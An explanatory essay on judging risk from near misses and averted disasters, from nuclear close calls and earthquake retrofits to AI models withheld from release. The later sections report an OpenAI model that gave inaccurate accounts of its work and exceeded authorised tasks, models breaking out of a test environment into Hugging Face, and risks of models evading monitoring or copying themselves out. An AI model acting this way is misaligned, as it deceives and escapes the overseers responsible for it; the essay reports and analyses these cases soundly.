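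Signorino and Tarar (2006) tried to account for strategic choice by fitting Huth and Russett's data directly with a theoretical model of how attackers and defenders respond to each other. They found, contrary to Huth's earlier analysis, that nuclear weapons do affect whether deterrence succeeds. The model correctly predicted over 96% of the potential attackers' actions. However, those actions come from the disputed list, and predicting that a state would hold back does not show that it ever intended to attack.

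## Close calls: what near-disasters say about a clean record

A dataset of wars doesn't record wars that nearly happened, so the 805 quiet pair-years of the nuclear-armed states would look the same even if half of them had come within minutes of disaster. To judge how safe a period with a clean record was, researchers therefore also study close calls, events that could have become disasters but did not. It is often hard to say whether a close call ended well because of a safeguard or by chance. The question is easiest to answer for natural hazards, where engineers can calculate how much worse an event might have been.

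### Replaying an event with a worse ending

Insurers estimate rare losses from records of past ones, but these records are short and often contain no extreme disaster. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, proposed getting more information from these records in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2017). For each past event, he asks what small change would have turned it into a disaster and how likely that change was. The answers form a table of alternative losses with a probability for each. Woo has since called the worse versions of events downward counterfactuals, a term from psychology. In early 2013, for example, a four-foot storm surge reached Boston at low tide. If it had come at high tide, the city would have had a flood of the size that planners expect once a century.

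The same reasoning raises the estimated baseline risk of an eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. A standard catalogue of volcanoes listed one eruption there, in 1630, which suggests a risk of under 0.3% a year. It left out three periods of unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which Woo interprets as failed eruptions. Multiplying the frequency of such episodes by the chance that one leads to an eruption gives about 1% a year, which implies a chance of roughly one in three. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

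Hindsight makes this kind of search look more powerful than it is. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo (2019) starts with an EgyptAir pilot who deliberately crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 and reaches the attacks of 11 September 2001 in four steps. The crash would have been worse near the coast, worse still in a crowded part of New York, and worst of all if the pilot had turned back and aimed at a skyscraper. Woo notes that Osama bin Laden drew a similar conclusion from the crash at the time. But an analyst in 1999 could have followed many other paths from the same event and had little reason to prefer this one.

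A warning is more convincing when someone gave it before the disaster. Woo (2024), in *Downward counterfactual search for cascading losses*, recounts that a Libyan hydrologist pointed out in 2022 that a 1959 storm would have broken the two dams above the city of Derna if they had existed then. Both dams collapsed in a storm in September 2023, and the flood devastated the city.

In *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* (2020), Lin, Jenkins and colleagues try to limit hindsight by having analysts decide in advance which changes to an event are acceptable, such as only those that leave it as probable as before, and when to stop searching. They illustrate the value of such changes with the 1971 San Fernando earthquake in California, which killed 64 people and damaged the top 30 feet of the Van Norman dam. The reservoir was about half full that day but had been nearly full exactly a year earlier.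 One study estimated that if the earthquake had come then, the dam might have failed and killed between 71,600 and 123,400 people. This alternative is easy to defend because an earthquake is about as likely in one year as in the next.

### Lives saved on a Saturday

An analyst can measure how much luck contributed to an outcome by supposing that the earthquake struck a year earlier or later. To measure what a safeguard contributed, the analyst can keep the hazard the same and remove the safeguard. Lallemant, Rabonza and colleagues (2022), in *Shedding light on avoided disasters*, a paper for a United Nations report, call the result "probabilistic lives saved" and apply the idea to a programme that strengthened school buildings in Nepal and to a cyclone evacuation in India.

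In *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe*, Rabonza, Lin and Lallemant (2022) calculate expected deaths in the schools with and without the strengthening work. The programme began in 1997 and had strengthened 300 schools by April 2015, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck. They had data on 70 of these, all in the Kathmandu Valley. For each school, they multiplied the number of people inside on a school day by the chance that the building would collapse under the shaking at its site, and then by the share of occupants who die in a collapse, which they put at 20%.

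By their figures, an unstrengthened masonry school at the site with the strongest shaking has a 4.3% chance of collapse. With 134 people inside, the average for the 70 schools, the expected number of deaths is 134 × 0.043 × 0.2, or about 1.2. Strengthening cuts the chance of collapse to a few in a million. Across all 70 schools, they estimated 25 deaths without the programme and none with it.

A single collapse in an average school would kill about 27 people, so the estimate of 25 lives saved amounts to roughly one collapse among the 70 schools. There was perhaps a 40% chance that all of them would have stood without strengthening. The estimate also depends heavily on the map of the shaking. When Rabonza and colleagues used one from the US Geological Survey, the number of lives saved rose to 68. They prefer the lower figure because its map better explains why Kathmandu suffered relatively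 little damage.

The earthquake also struck on a Saturday, when the schools were closed, so the programme can have saved hardly any pupils that day. The figure of 25 assumes that the earthquake struck during school hours. Classes take up only 15% of the hours in a year, so the figure falls to just under four if the earthquake could have struck at any hour. Rabonza and colleagues allowed for this in a second calculation, which covered all the earthquakes that might strike the valley. They found that strengthening all 5,029 schools in their database would cut expected deaths from 13 a year to one. That result is a better reason to pay for the work than the figure of 25.

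There is also direct evidence that the strengthening worked. According to PreventionWeb, a disaster-reduction website, 125 of the 160 strengthened schools in the most affected districts reported no damage and the other 35 had only hairline cracks. If ordinary schools had an average collapse risk of about 1.3%, as the 25 deaths imply, the chance that all 160 would have stood without strengthening was about 12%. Their survival is therefore roughly eight times as likely if strengthening prevented collapse as if it made no difference, or less than that if neighbouring schools tended to stand or fall together.

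Lallemant and colleagues describe four ways in which success becomes invisible, and the schools can illustrate all of them. A wider disaster can hide success, as the destruction elsewhere in Nepal drew attention away from the schools that stood. Success can be invisible by nature, because there is nothing to report when a building doesn't collapse. The hazard may not have arrived yet, as with a school strengthened in a town that hasn't had an earthquake since. Or chance may determine the outcome, as it did when the earthquake struck on a Saturday and the schools were closed.

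Because an evacuation changes who is in danger, estimating how many lives it saved in a cyclone means assuming the same storm had struck with people still at home. The hard part is choosing the death rate they would have faced. In the Indian state of Odisha, a cyclone killed about 10,000 people in 1999, while Cyclone Fani killed 64 there in 2019 after the authorities had moved more than a million people. The evacuation does not explain the whole difference, because the 1999 storm drove a much higher surge of seawater ashore, and buildings, roads and forecasts had improved by 2019.

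### Submarine B-59

Nobody has collapse curves for a nuclear crisis, and even the facts of the best-known close calls are in dispute. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Its batteries were almost flat, the air inside was at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and carbon dioxide. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) found that the American forces did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

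Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, gave the account that made the incident famous. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he recalls that one blast was stronger than the rest and the crew thought it was the end. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started above them. Then he controlled his temper, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

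Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the danger came later that night, after B-59 had surfaced. In a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), a research organisation in Washington, he said that Savitsky came up to the tower, thought the Americans were attacking, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

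Arkhipov's own account, a 1997 talk titled *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, mentions neither the torpedo nor his part in the decision. He said that an aircraft's searchlights had blinded the captain so badly that he could not give orders, and that when the captain could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that the captain might have dived by instinct, and that once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them.

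These accounts cannot all be right about when the order came or whether anyone received it. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not on board. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59, but according to the National Security Archive, the commanders spent almost 40 years trying to suppress the story. The Russian records of the operation are still classified. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote, although in the popular version three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats that version but calls the details controversial.

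It is also unclear what would have happened without Arkhipov. On another of the submarines, the officer responsible for the nuclear weapon warned his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, according to the National Security Archive. He may have meant a physical lock or only a rule, and a frightened captain who believed the war had begun might have ignored a rule.

### The alarm of September 1983

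Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker where Soviet officers used satellites to watch for missile launches. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that the system reported one American missile on its way, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed these. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (PIR Center, 2020) notes that the Western press has told the story since 1993, often presenting Petrov as the man who saved the world.

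There is little doubt that the alarm occurred or that Petrov judged it correctly, although one semi-official Russian account dates the alarm to July. The dispute is about what would have happened if he had confirmed it. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed the Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide and would have retaliated.

Other specialists reply that this assumes the Soviet Union planned to launch as soon as it detected an attack, as the United States could. On their account, Soviet forces were organised to absorb a first strike and retaliate with what survived, or at most to launch after the first warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and there were at least three levels of command between his bunker and a decision. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically. If everyone above him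 had believed it, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, then waited for explosions that would not have come.

This is a strong argument about Soviet plans, but leaders who believed that missiles were minutes away might not have followed those plans. Petrov could not have known how they would react.

### Ten incidents at 2% each

Suppose historians agreed on a list of ten such incidents and thought each had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance that all ten would end peacefully is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one war. The 2% is a guess, though, and a different guess would change the result a lot.

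| Chance of war per incident | Chance of at least one war in ten | Likelihood ratio favoring no risk at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 2% | 18% | 1.22 |
| 5% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 65% | 2.9 |

The last column shows that the peaceful endings do little to correct a bad guess. The estimate therefore has to come from the details of each incident, which end where the imagined war begins. For B-59, it requires judging whether the crew would have fired, whether the torpedo would have hit an American ship, whether the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons, and whether either side could then have stopped. If each of the four steps toward war had a 50% chance, the chance of war was 6%. At 80% each it was 41%, and at 20% each it was 0.2%.

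The incidents are also not independent. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the safeguards are poor, in which case each incident carries a 10% risk of war, and that otherwise there is no risk. The average risk per incident is 2%, but the chance of at least one war in ten incidents is 13%, compared with 18% if the incidents were independent, because all the risk lies in the case where the safeguards are poor. The peaceful record is also more informative. After ten incidents without a war, the chance that the safeguards are poor falls from 20% to 8%, and the risk in the next incident falls from 2% to 0.8%. If the risk had been known to be 2%, ten peaceful endings would not have changed it.

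Dependence between incidents can also raise the risk. Several of the most frightening incidents happened during the Cuban crisis, when each side was ready to believe that an attack had begun. A false alarm that would have been harmless in a quiet month was more dangerous then. The list of ten is also almost certainly incomplete. The public knew nothing about the torpedo on B-59 until a Russian newspaper reported it in 1995.

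### Safeguards or luck

A long run of close calls without a war may show resilience, since something stopped each one from escalating. Resilient organisations, which political scientists call high-reliability organisations, back up every component, train constantly and learn from their mistakes. The close calls may instead show that the system kept failing and that luck prevented a war.

Scott Sagan, whose reply to Van Evera appeared earlier, compared the two views in his 1993 book on American nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety*. He had expected the evidence to favor the first, but the documents he found led him towards the second. In one case, a safeguard created the danger. In October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, and at Volk Field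 in Wisconsin faulty wiring sounded the signal for pilots to take off instead. Interceptors carrying nuclear weapons were already moving when an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

Benoît Pelopidas, who criticised the proliferation forecasts, argues that scholars and officials have too readily inferred from peaceful endings that somebody was in control. He calls an outcome lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control, for example because the controls had failed or the people in charge did not know about the danger. American commanders hunting B-59 did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo, so their caution cannot explain why nobody fired it.

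Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what stopped each incident and how many other barriers would still have had to fail. In 1989 a Boeing 747 trying to land at Heathrow in fog cleared a hotel roof by twelve feet, according to Woo, and no other barrier remained to prevent a disaster. If the critics of the Petrov story are right, the 1983 alarm was much further from war, because three levels of command and a policy of waiting for explosions would also have had to fail. By Ketov's account, the only barriers on B-59 were a blocked stairway, a calm officer who happened to be on the right submarine, and perhaps a rule about arming the torpedo.

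The barriers also have to be independent. If each of three remaining barriers would fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together once in a thousand times. If a single fault can disable all of them, they may fail together once in ten times. Commanders who all relied on the same satellite signal in 1983 were in effect one barrier, whereas ground radars were a separate source of information. It also matters whether the same safeguard would work again. A second sensor can check every alarm, but a navy can't plan on a signalling officer blocking the stairs.

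Some industries routinely calculate how close an event came to an accident. In January 2015 a winter storm cut both high-voltage lines to the Pilgrim nuclear power plant in Massachusetts. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but staff then failed to open a valve supplying cooling water. Woo notes that the plant's safety assessment, which traces how combinations of faults could lead to an accident, could show how close the plant came to a serious one. Military organisations have rarely published anything comparable, and the people who know most about a close call often have reasons to keep quiet.

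### How people misread near misses

Even when people know the details, they tend to treat a near miss as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making, told students, NASA staff and space contractors about a project manager who skipped a review and left a possible design fault uninvestigated. In one version, the spacecraft worked. In another, a fault appeared, but the craft kept working because it happened to be at the right angle to the sun. In a third, the angle was wrong and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure, although the decisions were identical.

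In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that they knew had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who had no such information. The officials who cleared the shuttle launches before Challenger were in the same position as the first group.

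Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on which part of the event people notice. When a description of a past hurricane mentioned only that the house had escaped, people became less willing to protect themselves against the next one. When it also mentioned damage that had almost reached them, they became more willing. An investigation that records what nearly went wrong may therefore improve safety more than one that reports only that the safeguards held.

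### A record that only survivors can read

Extinction is a special case because anyone who looks back at the record will find that it hasn't happened. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this leads people to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters, and called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

Their argument can be illustrated with 100 planets, each with a 50% chance of suffering a huge catastrophe in a certain period. Only one in ten of the struck planets goes on to have intelligent observers. On average, 50 planets escape and all of them have observers, while 50 are struck and five of those have observers. An observer on one of these 55 planets has only a 9% chance of finding the catastrophe in the planet's past, although the true risk was 50%. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and observers arise after it with probability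 Q, the chance of finding it in the planet's past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). For any P below 1, this chance falls towards zero as Q does.

The size of the distortion depends on how completely the catastrophe removes observers. Nuclear war might kill billions and still leave survivors to record it. If P were 18% and Q were 90%, the formula would give 16.5%, so the distortion would be small. The argument matters far more for asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions large enough to have prevented humans from evolving.

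The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record doesn't necessarily mislead us about the risk just because nobody can observe their own extinction. Suppose there are 100 safe planets, where the catastrophe never happens, alongside the 100 dangerous ones, and you don't know which kind you live on. All 100 safe planets have observers with a clean record, but only 50 of the dangerous ones do, so a clean record favors safety by two to one. Taking the record at face value gives the same ratio, since a dangerous planet had a 50% chance of escaping. Your existence is itself evidence of safety because half the dangerous planets have no observers left.

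The disagreement is about whether your existence counts as evidence. If you take it as given and ask only how likely a clean record is for those who exist, the probability is 100% on a safe planet and 91% on a dangerous one, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.1. Defenders of this approach point out that you could not have observed your own nonexistence. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports the opposite view. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

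The problem is milder for nuclear war, because many people alive today were also alive during the Cuban crisis. Their survival is evidence in the same way that a patient's survival of an operation is. It is harder to say what we can infer from the absence of catastrophes that would have kept humans from ever existing, but for impacts from space the Moon offers a partial check. It is in the same part of the solar system as the Earth, and its craters would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived to count them.

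## AI models held back from release

Investigators can study a close call because something began to go wrong. When an AI company decides not to release a model, there is no such event to study, and the main record is the company's own account of what it feared. The decision still implies that people would have come to harm if the company had released the model.

Rival companies often build models with similar abilities within months, so holding one back usually only delays the danger. The baseline risk is therefore the chance of serious harm during the delay if the company had released the model at the start. Once a similar model is public, outsiders can roughly test that baseline by watching what people do with it. The test works differently for GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back in April 2026, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September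 2026.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then continue a passage a user starts. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to VentureBeat, the company feared that malicious people would misuse the larger versions, for example to automate deepfakes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, presents releasing the versions in stages as a way to leave time between releases to study risks and benefits.

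CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that OpenAI published a larger version in May, another in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In August, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the August version, or a partner's findings, could still change its plan for the largest one.

With the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) but had found no instances of either. It conceded that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves. Several researchers had already replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance, but later changed his mind.

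The absence of known major misuse of GPT-2 before November 2019 could mean either that the delay worked or that hardly anyone wanted to misuse the model. The period afterwards is better evidence, because anyone could then download the largest version, as OpenAI had worried about, and still no major misuse came to public attention. Little had changed during the nine-month delay to protect people. Researchers had worked on programs that detect machine-written text, but OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect. The baseline risk for GPT-2 was therefore probably low.

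How strongly a year without reported misuse counts against delaying a model's release depends on whether anyone would have noticed the misuse. Suppose a critic thought that releasing GPT-2 carried no risk, and a defender of the delay thought there was a 50% chance of serious misuse in the first year. If all serious misuse comes to light, a year without reports is twice as likely on the critic's view. But machine-written spam looks much like any other spam. If only one serious misuse in five would come to light, the defender should put the chance of a year without reports at 90%, which makes such a year only 1.11 times as likely on the critic's view.

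OpenAI also predicted that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent. GPT-2's record is not a test of that prediction, because the model's text was neither reliable nor coherent.

### Claude Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic's fear in April 2026 was more specific. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic warned that these skills could speed up attacks if the model were broadly available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic worried less about the model finding flaws than about it turning them into complete attacks. A draft announcement, leaked about two weeks before the launch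 and quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, predicted a wave of models that would far outpace defenders.

Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, more than 40 other organisations also got access, and the company committed up to $100 million in free use. The partners were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic named a harm, a way to prevent it and a rough deadline, so its claim is easier to check than the one OpenAI made in 2019.

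It is less clear what would have happened without the programme. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Logan Graham, the company never formally planned to make this version generally available. If Anthropic would have kept the model private anyway, Project Glasswing deserves credit for the flaws it repaired but not for preventing a public release. Graham also said that feedback had been "overwhelmingly clear" and that the company then decided to launch the model this way, which suggests a wider launch had at least been possible.

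Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects with the model, which reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

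Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 fixed findings out of 26,153, and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, more than twice the number in the ledger. The ledger covers only the open-source scan, so it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. Those repairs may be most of the benefit, but outsiders cannot count them.

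### When other models caught up

The head start was short. In April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking with it. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

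Open-weight models matter more for this test, because anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run them unobserved. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that these models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. If that gap holds for Mythos, an open equivalent was due in October or November 2026, whether or not Anthropic released it. Holding Mythos back could therefore give defenders about half a year of extra time.

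Epoch AI's leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August. Six to seven months earlier, in January or February, Anthropic had not yet launched Mythos Preview. Other test results also suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. But on a timed test of building attacks, the skill Anthropic feared most, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 could still do real damage. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn a browser's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

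Statistics for the first half of 2026 show little sign of a surge in attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. They exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in comparable earlier periods, even though the number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The security company Recorded Future (2026) concluded that AI had mostly augmented existing methods of attack. But these figures mostly cover months when Mythos was restricted, so they are weak evidence of what attackers would have done with it.

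Worse problems followed in the autumn, when several researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a huge share of the world's websites. The blog post *The Hackening* (2026) cites a report by Amazon that attackers were exploiting a flaw by 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. According to The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, some operators doubted that they could patch in time and took their sites offline, which contributed to outages on government websites in Europe and elsewhere. The attackers may have found the flaw without AI, but it had remained after six months of Project Glasswing, and one security team rediscovered it with a one-line request to a leading model.

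In November a run of outages hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, banks and a classified network at the NSA. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* quotes the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth, who saw the beginnings of a "vulnpocalypse" but accepted that faulty updates had probably caused most of the failures. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only the NSA outage to AI. Staff there were patching a flaw that researchers had discovered with heavy AI assistance. Hurried repairs can do harm, and a model that finds flaws faster than people can safely fix them adds to that harm even when only defenders have it.

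The more defenders achieve during a delay, the less we can learn from its aftermath about whether they needed it. Suppose that releasing Mythos in April, with nobody prepared, would have carried a 40% chance of a damaging wave of attacks within six months, and that six months of repairs cut this to 10%. An equally capable model then spreads, and no wave follows. That outcome is 1.11 times (1/0.9) as likely if the ability was never dangerous as if it was. Without the repairs, the ratio would have been 1.67 (1/0.6).

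A wave of attacks would show that the ability was dangerous and that the repairs had been insufficient. Autumn 2026 fell somewhere between a wave and a quiet period. The test has also barely begun, because most of the models that match Mythos still have safeguards or access limits. We could learn more by comparing software that partners scanned with similar software that nobody scanned, but the partners include some of the richest technology companies in the world, which would have been better defended anyway.

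### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain also said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks.

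Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the *Journal* did not name them. OpenAI had been more open about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed that model's release in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's later safety overview described its precautions and compared the model's resistance to misuse with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

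Outsiders can be fairly confident that OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had a launch month. They cannot estimate the harm without knowing how often the model exceeded its instructions, how often its predecessor did, and what share of those cases would have hurt somebody. Suppose users had given it 100 million tasks a month. One more serious incident per million tasks than with the older model would have meant 100 extra incidents a month, while one more per billion would have meant one every ten months. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out either rate.

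The baseline rate of harm was probably not zero. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another of its models accessed an Australian health database. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Those incidents happened during development, so they do not show how often a released model would do similar things for ordinary customers.

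Later events will also not test the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in the way they can test the decisions on GPT-2 and Mythos. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and Anthropic held back Mythos because of abilities that rivals also wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault that every company is trying to remove from its own models. If a rival releases a deceptive model and it does damage, the damage will depend on how that model misbehaves, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have misbehaved in the same way.

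| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company state the feared harm in advance? | Broadly: deceptive text and other misuse | Specifically: attacks on flaws in widely used software | It described the behaviour, not the damage |
| Would it otherwise have released the model? | Yes, and it did after nine months | Unclear | Yes, in October |
| Did the ability later spread? | Yes, through OpenAI and others | Partly, often with safeguards | Not applicable |
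| Did anyone measure the outcome? | OpenAI looked for misuse | Partly: flaws found, patched and exploited | No |

### Publicity, cost and timing

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its power. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Garrity wrote that AI-assisted discovery of flaws had been overhyped relative to the evidence, though he did not think the risk was imaginary.

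Anthropic responds that publishing details before users have installed a patch would help attackers, and that software companies normally wait up to 90 days. In May it could fairly say that most of the patches were still to come. This defence weakened in July, when Garrity counted more than 150 findings that had passed Anthropic's own deadline without an update to the ledger. Outside testing does support Anthropic's claim about the model's ability. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. Schneier's objection is about finding flaws, so it largely doesn't address Anthropic's main worry, which is about building attacks.

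Cost is another possible motive. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), and a company without enough computing power to serve everyone would have reason to ration an expensive model. Anthropic wrote that it restricted the model "largely" because of its hacking skills, so it may have had other reasons. It also stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the decision.

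Commercial timing could explain why the restriction ended so soon. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said its new safeguards were robust enough for release and so cautious that they would sometimes block harmless requests. A company that wanted to sell the model quickly would have said the same, but would have had less reason to annoy its customers with strict safeguards.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, in a month when its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower AI development. The decision supported that message and kept OpenAI from selling a defective product, since few businesses want software that misreports what it has done. But the conference was an awkward time to lose a new flagship model, and Jain described the decision as a trade-off. Giving up a planned launch is better evidence of sincerity than delaying GPT-2, which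 was a research model, not a product. It shows that OpenAI took the fault seriously, but not that OpenAI knew how much harm the fault would have caused.

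## What evidence AI safety claims would need

When a company holds a model back, it shows that it is worried about that model. It usually claims that the models it keeps using pose a low risk. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment as "low". Misalignment means, roughly, that something in a model's processing steers it towards conduct that a well-informed person would object to. Anthropic was concerned with the worst forms, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The rating covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that the company does not plan to release.

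METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with the rating, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards, or to the training meant to make the models behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

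### Limited ability or good safeguards

Anthropic and METR therefore roughly agree on how large the risk is but differ over what keeps it low. The difference is one of degree, because both arguments start from a limit on the models' abilities. Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's monitoring without leaving signs. But it also relies on tests of the models' behaviour and on monitoring that should catch whatever the tests miss.

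The cause matters because it determines how risky the next model will be. Suppose a highly capable model with no safeguards would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe a year. If METR is right, limited ability alone might cut this to 0.1%, and safeguards alone only to 5%. Together, if they work independently, they would cut it to 0.05%. If the two figures were swapped, so that safeguards reduced the risk more, the combined risk would still be 0.05%, so a correct rating of today's models could not show which explanation is right. But for a new model with the same safeguards and without those limits, the risk would be 5% if METR is right and 0.1% if the safeguards were responsible.

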